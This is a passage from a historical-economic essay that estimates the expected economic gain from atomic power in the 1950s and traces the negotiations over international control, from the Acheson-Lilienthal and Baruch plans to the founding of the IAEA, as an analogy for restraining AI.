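| Operation and maintenance | 1.0 |
| Uranium, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and fuel inventory | 5.0 |
| Credit for selling the plutonium | −2.0 |
| Net cost | 10.0 |

The plant and its operation alone cost 7 mills, as much as the conventional power in his example costs in total. Even with free fuel, a utility with no plutonium to sell would only have broken even. On these numbers $c$ is zero, so the gain is also zero.

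Tybout calculated that raw uranium would cost only 0.0187 mills per kilowatt-hour if reactors could eventually use a third of it, against a total cost of 7 to 10 mills. Most of the fuel cost in Mayer's table came from fabricating the fuel and reprocessing it afterwards. Even after the plutonium credit, Mayer put nuclear fuel at 3 mills, only slightly less than coal.

The result is sensitive to the cost of capital, which scientists tended to ignore. Mayer assumed that a plant would cost $200 per kilowatt of capacity, incur yearly charges of 13.5% of that, and produce half its maximum output over its lifetime. Each kilowatt of capacity would then cost $27 a year and generate 4,380 kilowatt-hours, or about 6 mills per kilowatt-hour. Every percentage point off the yearly charge would have saved nearly half a mill per kilowatt-hour. Engineers who thought of a reactor mainly as a machine that needed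 almost no fuel could easily miss this.

Young's example is John Cockcroft, the physicist who led Britain's atomic research. When Cockcroft was building a Cambridge college, the economist Frank Hahn explained to him how the interest rate affects how durable a building should be, and Cockcroft smiled and ordered more hand-made bricks. In 1957 he forecast that nuclear power would become cheaper than conventional power in both Britain and the United States.

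The Atomic Energy Commission's reactor chiefs, Kenneth Davis and Louis Roddis, assumed in their cost projections that plants would run at 70–80% of capacity. Tybout considered that normal only for a plant's first few years, and estimated that a lifetime average of 55% would make the power about 20% more expensive.

The NRC recounts that after Strauss's speech, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called electricity too cheap to meter "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called the phrase a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their prices.

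The Atlantic Council has reconstructed the figures, assuming that generation made up about 40% of a household's bill in the 1950s, with the rest paying for things like wires. If fuel and other variable costs were 4–5% of the cost of nuclear power, they would have made up only 1.6–2% of the bill. That probably understates the cost of fuel, which is 30% of the net cost in Mayer's table and so about 12% of the bill. Either way, most of the bill would have remained even if the fuel had been free. Even free coal would have cut a coal plant customer's bill by only about a fifth.

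### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds electricity use fixed, but people use more electricity when it gets cheaper. The usual correction is to add half the price fall on each extra unit. If a 40% fall in the cost of generation had raised consumption by 40%, a strong response since the price customers paid would have fallen by much less, the correction would be half of 40% of 40% of 1.2%, or about 0.1% of national income. Ordinary growth in demand mattered more. Tybout expected electricity use to grow by 6% a year until 1975. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year and the price of electricity kept pace with other prices, the share of income spent on generation would more than double in 25 years, and free fuel would by then be worth about 1.2% of income.

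These calculations cover existing uses, and cheap power could also create new industries. The Cowles researchers looked for such cases, but the examples Tybout took from their book are not very encouraging. Electrolysis could replace coal in making steel, but at a higher cost. A reactor could heat a whole district, but only where about 10,000 people lived in each square mile and winters were long and cold, as in parts of Chicago or Boston. A single house needed a heat source of about 25 kilowatts, far too small for an economical reactor, and even a small reactor might need several feet of concrete around it.

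These studies couldn't rule out that atomic power would create an industry nobody had thought of. But that possibility is a weak basis for a forecast, because the same could be said of any new technology.

The case for nuclear power was stronger in places without cheap coal. The US calculation above used coal at $8 a ton, but American coal delivered abroad cost $22 or more. At $22, the fuel alone cost about 9.5 mills, which would raise Mayer's conventional power from 7 mills to about 13. His 10-mill nuclear plant would then have saved almost a quarter. Mayer therefore saw a large and immediate European market for nuclear power at 12 to 15 mills, while in the United States power that cost more than 10 or 12 mills was "of little economic interest". But much of Europe's own coal cost less than the American imports. If it cost twice the American price, as Tybout's figures suggest, conventional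 power would have cost about 10.5 mills and the saving would nearly have disappeared. Such a small saving may be why confidence fell so quickly when cheap oil arrived.

Poor countries had the most to gain in theory. Tybout noted that in many of them railways could not economically carry coal more than 300 to 400 miles, and that a pound of uranium held as much heat as 1,260 tons of coal. But nuclear plants needed a great deal of capital, which these countries lacked. With its supporting fuel facilities, a large nuclear station cost $350 per kilowatt in the mid-1950s, against $135 for a coal station. A small nuclear station cost $600–700 per kilowatt, and countries without a national grid mostly needed small plants. India's first five-year plan provided for an 800% increase in diesel engines for pumping water to farms, and reactors could not directly replace these engines. Tybout concluded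 that atomic power might be attractive for some poor countries because of the cost of transporting fuel, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would industrialise them.

The optimists' best argument was that if coal and oil were running out, comparing atomic power with the coal of 1957 would understate its long-term value, because the alternative would be much more expensive fuel or less of it. Tybout tested this by estimating how much energy the world would need up to 2000 and how much coal, oil and gas it could extract at no more than twice the cost at the time.

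Tybout started from the relationship between energy and income. Between 1900 and 1950, real national income in the United States grew 3.83 times and energy consumption 3.48 times. Across 42 countries in 1952, income per head ranged from $43 in Burma to $1,857 in the United States, and energy use rose almost in proportion. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, though enthusiasts could read it as evidence that cheap energy makes countries rich. Tybout used it only to predict energy use from expected growth.

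He settled on 3% a year for US energy use. Past experience suggested less, but power stations and engines had become 2.7 times as efficient in half a century and couldn't keep improving at that rate, which pushed the estimate up. The shift from heavy industry to services pulled it down again. His results, in trillions of kilowatt-hours of heat, were these:

| Region | Needs, 1952–2000 (middle estimate) | Coal, oil and gas at up to twice current cost |
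|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,060 | 2,770 |
| Western and southern Europe | 512 | 1,520 |
| Latin America | 218 | 130 |
| World | 3,620 | 11,660 |

The United States had more than enough fuel for the rest of the century, as did the Soviet bloc and China. Western Europe had enough in the ground but couldn't mine it fast enough. Latin America and much of Africa and Asia would probably have had difficulty growing as projected on their own fuel. Tybout warned that his reserve figures could be wrong by a factor of two, but even half his American estimate would exceed the country's needs.

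He compared this with the energy in the world's uranium and thorium. He started from an estimate of 26 million tons, assumed that reactors would convert a third of it into usable fuel, and calculated a total of 168,000 trillion kilowatt-hours. That was 36 times his highest estimate of the energy the world would use by 2000, and about 17 times the energy in the world's affordable coal. Even if he had overestimated fivefold, atomic fuel would have held several times the energy of all the coal, oil and gas in his tables. Someone who looked only at this comparison could reasonably have concluded that the future economy would run on atomic power.

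Tybout didn't conclude that, because having the fuel didn't mean the country could use it for everything. Transport took 30% of American energy, and cars couldn't run on reactors. He expected nuclear power to supply about 5% of US energy in 1975, and he cited another forecaster's figures, which implied 10–20% in 2000. He thought it would be "generous" to expect more than a quarter to a third without great social changes, such as overhead electric wires along the main highways. The actual shares were about 3% in 1975 and 8% in 2000, so even a cautious economist expected too much, though he came much closer than the AEC did in 1973.

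Higher fuel costs would have raised the calculated gain, but not enormously. Tybout's tables went up to a doubling of the price of coal, at which free fuel would have been worth about 1% of American income in 1952 instead of 0.5%. Mayer doubted even the argument for building reactors early to save coal, because its supporters would have to show that the coal would be worth more later than the uranium, stainless steel and zirconium used up now.

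### Informed and public opinion

Mayer concluded from the available studies that it would be hard to show that the American economy needed nuclear power. The leading Southern power executives he surveyed thought utilities should build nuclear plants only when nuclear power cost no more than conventional power, calculated on the same basis. He wrote that if Americans wanted nuclear power for international prestige, someone would have to subsidise it.

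He did see one way the economic benefit might be large, which was for the United States to become a "nuclear workshop" supplying reactors to the world. McKinney's panel had put the foreign market at $30 billion, and TIME saw in the panel's report "a startling revolution in electric power, agriculture and industrial production". But even if foreign buyers had spent $30 billion within ten years, annual sales would have been about 1% of American national income. The gain would have been smaller than the sales, because the workers and factories could have made something else.

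Some well-informed people were less restrained. In September 1954, the month of Strauss's speech, *Into the Atom Age*, by The Economist's pseudonymous columnist Lynceus, called the development of atomic power "one of the great turning-points in the economic history of mankind". But Lynceus was writing about the very long run. He cited the Oxford physicist Francis Simon, who estimated that the world would come to rely mainly on nuclear fuels in about 2050. At an interest rate of 3%, a dollar of gain in 2050 was worth about six cents in 1954. Someone could therefore accept Lynceus's view and still think that limiting atomic energy would cost the present generation very little.

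Public spending isn't good evidence that officials expected more. Tybout estimated that the AEC had spent or committed $500–600 million on civilian power research by 1957, less than half the $1.4 billion that free fuel might have saved in a single year. A government could rationally have spent that much while thinking that success was unlikely and would have little effect on the economy. Tybout also reported that Davis had based his 1955 forecast of nuclear construction on a "bandwagon psychology" among utilities. Such a forecast could rest on the belief that utilities would copy each other, regardless of how much the reactors saved.

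Later results support the economists' sense of scale. US nuclear plants produced 341 billion kilowatt-hours in 1984, which Fermilab (1987) valued at $24 billion. That was roughly 0.6% of an economy of about $4 trillion, and it was the full value of the electricity rather than the saving over coal.

Much of the press and some officials, including Strauss and McKinney, therefore did expect nuclear energy to become economically central. Economists only partly shared that expectation. They took seriously the possibility that atomic power would matter a great deal to countries short of fuel, or to everyone after the cheap coal ran out, but they calculated that the US gain over the next few decades would be well under the 10–20% annual growth that Amodei considers plausible for AI. AI could lower the cost of labour, which is a far larger share of national income than electricity.

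The expected economic gain $G$ in the restraint argument therefore depended heavily on whom a government listened to. An American official who had read Mayer would have put it near zero. An Indian or Italian official could reasonably have put it much higher, and so could an American who had read only the newspapers. The diplomats who negotiated over international control in 1946 did not have this choice of sources, because Schurr's article did not appear until May 1947.

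## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

The diplomats of 1946 had a physicists' appraisal of what reactors could do. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, had written it for a committee advising the US Secretary of War. The panel saw "no significant limitations" on producing atomic heat and power on the scale of world consumption at the time, and it expected demonstration plants within a few years. It also thought atomic power would mostly supplement coal and oil, and that the benefits to research and medicine would probably exceed those of power.

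The State Department's five consultants quoted this appraisal at length in their March 1946 plan for international control. Most people know their work as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed them, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. The consultants called the appraisal "balanced and restrained" and warned that some of the hopes might prove illusory. Barnard and colleagues recorded that three of the five were executives, one each at General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell, so the group included people who knew what international ownership would mean for a private company.

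They were writing for American diplomats at the United Nations, where the General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January to propose controls. This commission was separate from the American agency of the same name, which did not exist yet.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants distrusted inspection of national plants because an inspector would have to work out whether the owners were misusing a lawful operation. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to do the dangerous work instead. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to prove what its owners intended. A government might hide one illegal operation, but a bomb programme needs a chain of them, and the consultants argued in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that an effort on that scale "should be impossible to hide".

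They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. The problems were getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they divided the field like this:

| Dangerous: the Authority only | Safe: open to nations and firms |
|---|---|
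| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Running small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on specially treated fuel, with some supervision |
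| Research on atomic explosives | |

The consultants expected the Authority to redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities as the technology changed. Of the activities they classed as safe, they considered power reactors the most marginal.

Only some power stations could be safe, however. The dangerous reactors, which made plutonium, also gave off a great deal of heat, so the Authority would generate electricity from them as a by-product. The safe stations would depend on fuel that only the Authority's plants could make, and the consultants estimated that the dangerous reactors would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe one. About half of the world's atomic power would therefore come from plants that no government or company could own. The plan thus restricted the use of atomic energy that most people expected to matter most to industry.

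It is harder to say how much economic gain a country would have given up, because the plan restricted ownership of the plants more than use of their electricity. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the Authority could hand over its power at the plant, leaving the host country to choose the site within its borders and decide how to transmit and use the electricity. But the Authority would have to choose host countries mainly for military balance, so that if a government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have plants too. A country with plenty of cheap coal might therefore get a large reactor while a country short of fuel waited.

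The consultants wanted the safe stations to be located on ordinary economic grounds. They suggested that nations might bid for them, reasoning that a country with cheap coal or water power would not offer more than its alternatives cost. At the coal prices of the mid-1950s, Italy would easily have outbid the United States. The Authority could not have licensed any of these stations until it had built up a stock of fuel, which would have taken several years.

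### Denaturing

The safe power stations depended on what the consultants called denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element that spoils the material for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. Because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, a government could not recover the bomb material by ordinary chemistry. It would need a separation plant like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller.

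The consultants wrote that future bomb designs might conceivably work with denatured material, and estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might have a few bombs in two or three years. The public thought denaturing was safer than the consultants did, partly because the government kept the technical details secret. General Leslie Groves, who still ran the bomb project, called together a group of its scientists to clear up the confusion.

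Their statement appears in the State Department's press release of 9 April on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), and its twelve signers included two of the consultants, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas. They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A government that already had the plants ready would need only some months, so nobody should count on even a year's warning without good reason to think that no such plants existed. They added that for some materials, denaturing would only make a bomb much weaker. They still expected it to help as part of a wider system, and noted that the consultants had never proposed to rely on it alone.

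Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that later events have not supported. Their judgment seems right for plutonium, since in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium. But it is too harsh for uranium, since the fuel in most power reactors today can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, much as the consultants said.

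The doubts about denaturing mattered economically because, if denatured fuel was not safe, the large power reactors would have counted as dangerous and the Authority would have had to own the entire atomic power industry. The consultants had already rejected a total monopoly because they thought it would change American industrial practice so much for the worse that international control might become impossible. Keeping the economic sacrifice moderate therefore depended on a technique that nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

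### Why the Authority was to develop atomic energy

The consultants wanted the Authority to build reactors as well as police them, partly to help it recruit. They wrote that an agency that only prohibited things would attract the kind of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. An agency that also developed atomic energy could recruit as the airlines did, because its staff would be "on the ground floor" of a growing enterprise.

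The consultants also expected an Authority that developed atomic energy itself to be better at detecting cheating. Its scientists would be the first to learn if a new discovery made a safe activity dangerous. Its engineers would visit national power stations to give technical advice, and the consultants thought these visits would reveal far more than a formal inspection. Because the Authority would lease out fuel instead of selling it, it would always have a reason to visit.

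The expected benefits were also one reason the consultants did not propose a complete ban. They conceded that if atomic energy had been good only for destruction, the case for suppressing it might have been very strong, and they noted that some responsible people wanted to suppress it anyway. They concluded that success would require "a system of safeguards which is built around these hopeful prospects". They also argued, independently of the benefits, that an army of inspectors enforcing a ban would be more than anyone could endure and would still not provide security.

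The people who designed the first plan for nuclear control believed that economic promise would make control easier. This is fairly weak evidence against the assumption that promise always works against restraint, since nobody ever set up the Authority and found out whether it could hire better inspectors. An agency that promotes reactors also has reasons to play down their dangers. Lilienthal had spent years at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which both produced electricity and regulated a river, so he may have been inclined to favor agencies that combined production and regulation.

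### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Commission, largely because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. His speech of 14 June, which atomicarchive.com reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but altered several of its terms.

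The best-known change was Baruch's demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which none of the five permanent members of the Security Council would be able to veto. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate. Critics, including Acheson and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said.

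Baruch also softened the economic restraint. The consultants wanted the Authority to own every dangerous plant, but Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership". He wanted uranium under the Authority's "dominion", with the precise arrangements depending on the economics of each deposit. Once the controls were in place, he wanted "as little interference as may be" with countries' economic plans and with existing private, corporate and state relationships.

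Zaidi and Dafoe read these changes as handing mining and refining back to private industry, and they suggest that Baruch may have wanted to protect companies' autonomy. The speech is vaguer. Baruch also said that nations should be free to produce atomic power only "to some extent", which sounds no more generous to industry than the consultants' offer of about half. Still, commercial interests probably affected the American position by narrowing the restraint, though they didn't lead the government to withdraw it.

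The order of the steps was a much more serious problem for the Soviet Union. Under both versions, the United States could keep making bombs at first. Acheson's committee had stressed this in its covering letter, and Baruch said that production would stop only once an adequate system was working and the punishments were settled. Meanwhile, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that under the plan they would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

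*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured the American public that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil and the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this too.

### The Soviet objections

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. The United States was never likely to agree, since it was the only country with bombs to destroy. Gromyko later said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI's *international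 control*, part of a US Department of Energy history.

Most of the Soviet complaints were about the American monopoly and Soviet sovereignty. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Inspectors could find the mines and plants of the secret Soviet bomb programme, exposing them to attack. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be in reality "probably… American", because the United States and its allies had most of the votes at the UN.

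Gromyko also objected on economic grounds. On 5 March 1947 he told the Security Council that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to a newspaper report headlined *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He said that international management, taken to its logical conclusion, would have countries splitting the profits according to their shares, and that the Soviet Union could not allow a control authority to interfere with a state's economic life.

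The objection had some substance, because the Soviet government planned where to build power stations and factories, and an Authority that owned half of all atomic power would have taken some of those decisions away from it. The consultants themselves had asked how an international agency could dispose of "vast amounts of byproduct power" inside a national economy, and answered only that they thought it could be managed.

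But apart from the remark about profits, Gromyko was complaining that foreigners would make the Soviet Union's economic decisions, not that the plan would make the country poorer. That is mostly an objection about sovereignty. It also depended on the Soviet belief that the foreigners would be hostile. Soviet officials might have tolerated a neutral agency that placed reactors sensibly and charged a fair price, but they did not expect one.

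Gromyko made this speech more than two months after the outcome was clear. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Commission had voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947, but the negotiators never reached agreement.

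A later Soviet document suggests that the objection about the bomb weighed more. By 1948 the negotiators were discussing quotas for atomic production, a largely economic subject. A draft directive from that November, in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, told the Soviet delegation that quotas would be useless unless countries first prohibited atomic weapons.

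### How much of the failure was economic

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. One was the problem of stages, since any sequence of steps toward control would favour one side. Another was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials had little interest in giving up the bomb, which some called "the winning weapon", and they expected to keep their lead for years. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and probably would not have accepted any form of control. Disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran were also worsening relations between the two countries.

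This account hardly mentions expected economic gain. Zaidi and Dafoe also list circumstances in which control might have succeeded, such as equal military strength, Stalin dying earlier, or leaders worrying much more about an arms race. None involves atomic energy having a lower economic value.

In terms of the earlier inequality, both governments seem to have thought in 1946 that the military advantage $M$ alone exceeded the security $S$. If so, the talks would have failed even if atomic energy had had no civilian use.

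That also limits what the episode can show. When military motives are enough to defeat a plan, its failure doesn't show whether economic motives alone would have defeated it. Defenders of the uniqueness claim can fairly say that the claim wasn't tested in 1946, but they can't use the plan's failure as evidence for it.

Not everyone thinks failure was so certain. Owen Summerscales, the editor of a Los Alamos laboratory magazine, writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the consultants' version but rejected Baruch's immediately. Oppenheimer thought Baruch's plan was a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement, and he blamed the United States for working through the UN instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. The Soviet documents fit Zaidi and Dafoe's view better, though, since Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav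 Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe admit they relied mainly on American history because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Oppenheimer's complaint was about diplomacy, so his explanation isn't economic either.

The economic promise of atomic energy may still have hurt the plan indirectly. The consultants wanted to keep the benefits, so they designed an agency that would own mines and power stations inside other countries, which gave Gromyko much to object to. A simple ban on atomic energy would not have created an agency that could interfere with the Soviet economy, but it would still have required inspectors to search for secret plants. Stalin's resistance to inspectors was one of the main obstacles, so the indirect effect was probably small.

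### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

While the UN talks were going on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act made the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissile material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could work for the AEC as contractors, but they could not own a reactor that made significant amounts of plutonium, or the fuel for any reactor. The Act also restricted patents and made information about atomic energy secret unless the AEC released it.

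In the Act's opening section, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect the economy, but thought it reasonable to expect profound changes in the American way of life. It nevertheless set no date for letting private business into the field. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the political fight over the law was mainly about whether civilians or the military should have control, rather than about industry's prospects.

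This is a real case of a government restraining something it expected to be valuable, but it is less impressive than it sounds. The government planned to develop atomic energy itself, so it wasn't giving up the gain. The restriction also sacrificed little at the time, because weapons had priority for the country's atomic resources and no company could have built a competitive power station in 1946. Finally, Congress didn't need any other government's agreement, which made this restraint much easier to adopt than an international one.

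The Act also barred the AEC from sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. On paper, this made industrial help a reward for international control. Because the UN talks failed, Congress never made the declaration, and the ban lasted eight years, with one narrow exception added in 1951. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, lost most of its access to American work and built its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

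The 1954 Act let companies build and own reactors under an AEC licence, but they could not own the fuel. It also let the AEC share civilian technology with foreign governments that promised not to use it for weapons.

The timing gives the uniqueness claim some support, because the restriction on private reactors lasted only until civilian power began to look achievable. But Congress acted in 1954 more out of rivalry with other countries than from any pressing need for atomic power. The old rule was also losing its purpose. It had depended on American secrecy, but by 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union had their own bombs and reactors, so refusing to share civilian technology mostly meant that other countries would get it from someone else.

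## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953 to 1957

In his speech *Atoms for Peace* (1953), delivered to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissile material from their own stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it to medicine, farming and other peaceful uses, with the special purpose of bringing electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". He told the delegates that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future", though American reactors had so far generated only trivial amounts of electricity. The American ban on sharing industrial atomic knowledge remained in force for almost nine months after the speech.

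Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech proposed that the nuclear states share materials and knowledge, but not that recipients accept checks in return, though writers usually describe the plan as a bargain that included both. He even called it a "great virtue" of the plan that governments could start without the suspicions that worldwide inspection would arouse. He meant to restrain the nuclear powers, since material they gave away couldn't go into their own bombs. This would have restrained the Soviet Union more, because the United States had by far the larger stockpile and would have lost a smaller share of it by matching Soviet contributions. Negotiators added the checks on recipients over the next three years.

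Eisenhower also thought that the United States would lose little by sharing. According to Holl and colleagues, he regarded American nuclear knowledge as a wasting asset, because other countries would eventually acquire it on their own. He wanted to use the lead while it could still win allies and customers. One official spoke of an "Atomic Marshall Plan", after the aid programme that had helped rebuild western Europe.

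### The Soviet Union joins the talks

In March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the agency. Molotov replied that peaceful uses of atomic energy could increase the production of weapons, and the Soviet government repeated its old demand that countries renounce the bomb first. Molotov was right about the physics, since reactors make plutonium. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop stockpiles of weapon-grade material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

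The United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union and drafted a statute with seven other countries, five of which it had invited because they produced uranium. It was now less keen on the fuel bank, since it saw little point in handing over American material if the Soviets gave nothing. In November 1954 the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might arrange transfers between countries without ever holding the material itself.

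The Soviet government had already begun to separate the agency from its demand for a ban. In July 1955 it joined the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. David Holloway, in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, explains that the Soviet government saw chances for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy around the world. A government could hold these views without believing in cheap atomic power, as long as it believed that other countries wanted such power.

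In October 1956 the United States promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960. By NTI's estimate of what a first-generation bomb needs, the 5,000 kilograms was enough for about 200 bombs after further enrichment, while the Soviet offer was enough for two. If reactors had split every atom of the 5,000 kilograms and power stations had turned 30% of the heat into electricity, the yield would have been about 32 billion kilowatt-hours, by Tybout's figure for the heat in a pound of uranium. The United States generated that much electricity in about three weeks.

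### India's objections and the plutonium compromise

Governments had the more restrictive option of holding back civilian atomic energy until the world was safer. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, considered it in *Atoms for Peace*. They feared that sharing fissile material without safeguards would soon put many states in a position to make bombs. But they rejected delay, arguing that demand for power was growing quickly, conventional fuels would soon be short, and waiting would hold back living standards. Tybout's fuel estimates from the same year were much less alarming.

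So in this case the economic promise did work against restraint. Two people close to the talks cited it as their reason for ruling out a limit on economic use, and they seem to have expected a larger gain than the economists did. That left a middle course, in which countries could have the technology if they accepted safeguards.

In February 1956 Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined the drafting group. The United States now proposed detailed inspection rules, and India objected to three things:

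- It wanted each agreement to specify its own safeguards, so that some could be lighter than the statute's standard set.
- It wanted the agency to stop keeping accounts of natural uranium, which India planned to use in a reactor called CIRUS. Bhabha argued that such accounting favoured countries with their own uranium, which would never need to ask the agency for any.
- It wanted states to keep the plutonium their reactors made, under safeguards, instead of depositing the surplus with the agency.

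The rule on plutonium caused the most trouble. Bhabha complained that it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's Board of Governors, dominate the countries the agency helped. Because safeguards would follow the material through each new generation of fuel, a country that once accepted help might never be free of them. His worry was partly economic. India had little uranium but a great deal of thorium, and Bhabha planned to use plutonium from its first reactors to start breeder reactors that would eventually run on thorium. A board that controlled the plutonium could have delayed the whole programme.

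Even a country without such plans could lose money in theory, since Mayer's costs for nuclear power included a credit for selling the plutonium. But Bechhoefer and Stein noted that plutonium had few peaceful uses yet, and that the agency couldn't pay for it until there were more. The American negotiators worried that India's proposal would leave stockpiles of plutonium around the world that had no immediate use but could later supply a bomb programme.

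The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, mostly took India's side at the conference on the statute, which opened in New York in September 1956 with 82 countries. He said that inspecting only the recipients violated their sovereignty and "would no doubt slow down" their use of atomic energy. A year earlier the Soviet government had asked for a strong inspection system, so Zarubin was probably courting the poorer countries as well as defending them. Several of those countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. Indonesia's representative had already warned the UN against repeating the first industrial revolution, which had divided the world into manufacturers and suppliers of raw materials.

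Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. The French and Swiss delegations helped find a compromise that let a state keep as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors "existing or under construction". It would deposit the rest with the agency and could get it back promptly when it had a use for it. The accounting requirements still covered natural uranium. India therefore couldn't stockpile plutonium for breeders it had only planned, but it risked only a delay if the board was slow to return the material. The conference then approved the statute unanimously.

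Poorer countries accepted rules they disliked partly because they wanted the technical assistance that came with them. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, the promise of this assistance, including reactors, isotopes and fellowships, attracted many nations.

### What inspectors could do

The statute came into force on 29 July 1957. Under the IAEA's rules for projects it assisted, its powers and their limits were as follows:

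| Subject | What the agency could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Examine and approve the design of reactors and other equipment | It could judge only military use, safety and whether safeguards would work |
| Records | Require operating records and progress reports | They covered only the project concerned |
| Spent fuel | Approve the method of extracting plutonium and take the surplus | The state kept what it could use and could reclaim the rest for peaceful use |
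| Access | Send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" needed to check safeguarded items, and to the people who handled them | It had to consult the state on the choice of inspectors, and the state could send escorts if they caused no delay |
| Violations | Report the state to all members and the UN, cut off help, ask for its materials back and suspend its membership | It had no means of seizing anything |

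Bechhoefer and Stein called the inspection powers unprecedented, and in 1956 they probably were. But joining the agency did not by itself subject a state to inspection. According to Fischer, a member's only legal duty was to pay its share of the agency's costs. Inspectors could come only if the state took help from the agency or asked for safeguards, as it might do jointly with a country that had sold it a reactor.

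The statute also did not forbid countries to make nuclear weapons. A country could use the agency's fuel in one reactor under inspection and make plutonium for bombs in another, and inspectors had no general right to look for hidden plants. India's delegation pointed out that the agency's fuel might then free the country's own uranium for weapons, and suggested that no state with a military programme should get help, but the conference did not adopt this rule. The nuclear powers, which were unlikely to ask the agency for anything, did not have to open any of their plants to inspection.

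States promised not to use the agency's help for any "military purpose," but the negotiators did not define that term either. France proposed limiting it to nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have allowed a country to run a submarine on the agency's fuel. France withdrew the amendment, and the conference left such cases for the Board of Governors to decide.

Thailand's delegation proposed letting any state invite the agency to inspect all of its atomic activities. Some delegates thought this naive, since they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors, and the drafters did not bother to work out how to recover the costs. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

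The American planners of 1946 had rejected inspection of national plants as too weak. In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) finds that the governments of the 1950s knew the drawbacks of their compromises but accepted them because they thought an imperfect system was better than none. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned half of the world's atomic power, whereas the new agency would own almost nothing. The agency would therefore restrain the economic use of atomic energy much less, which is probably a large part of why countries as far apart as India, the Soviet Union and the United States could all vote for it.

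### Bilateral agreements and Euratom

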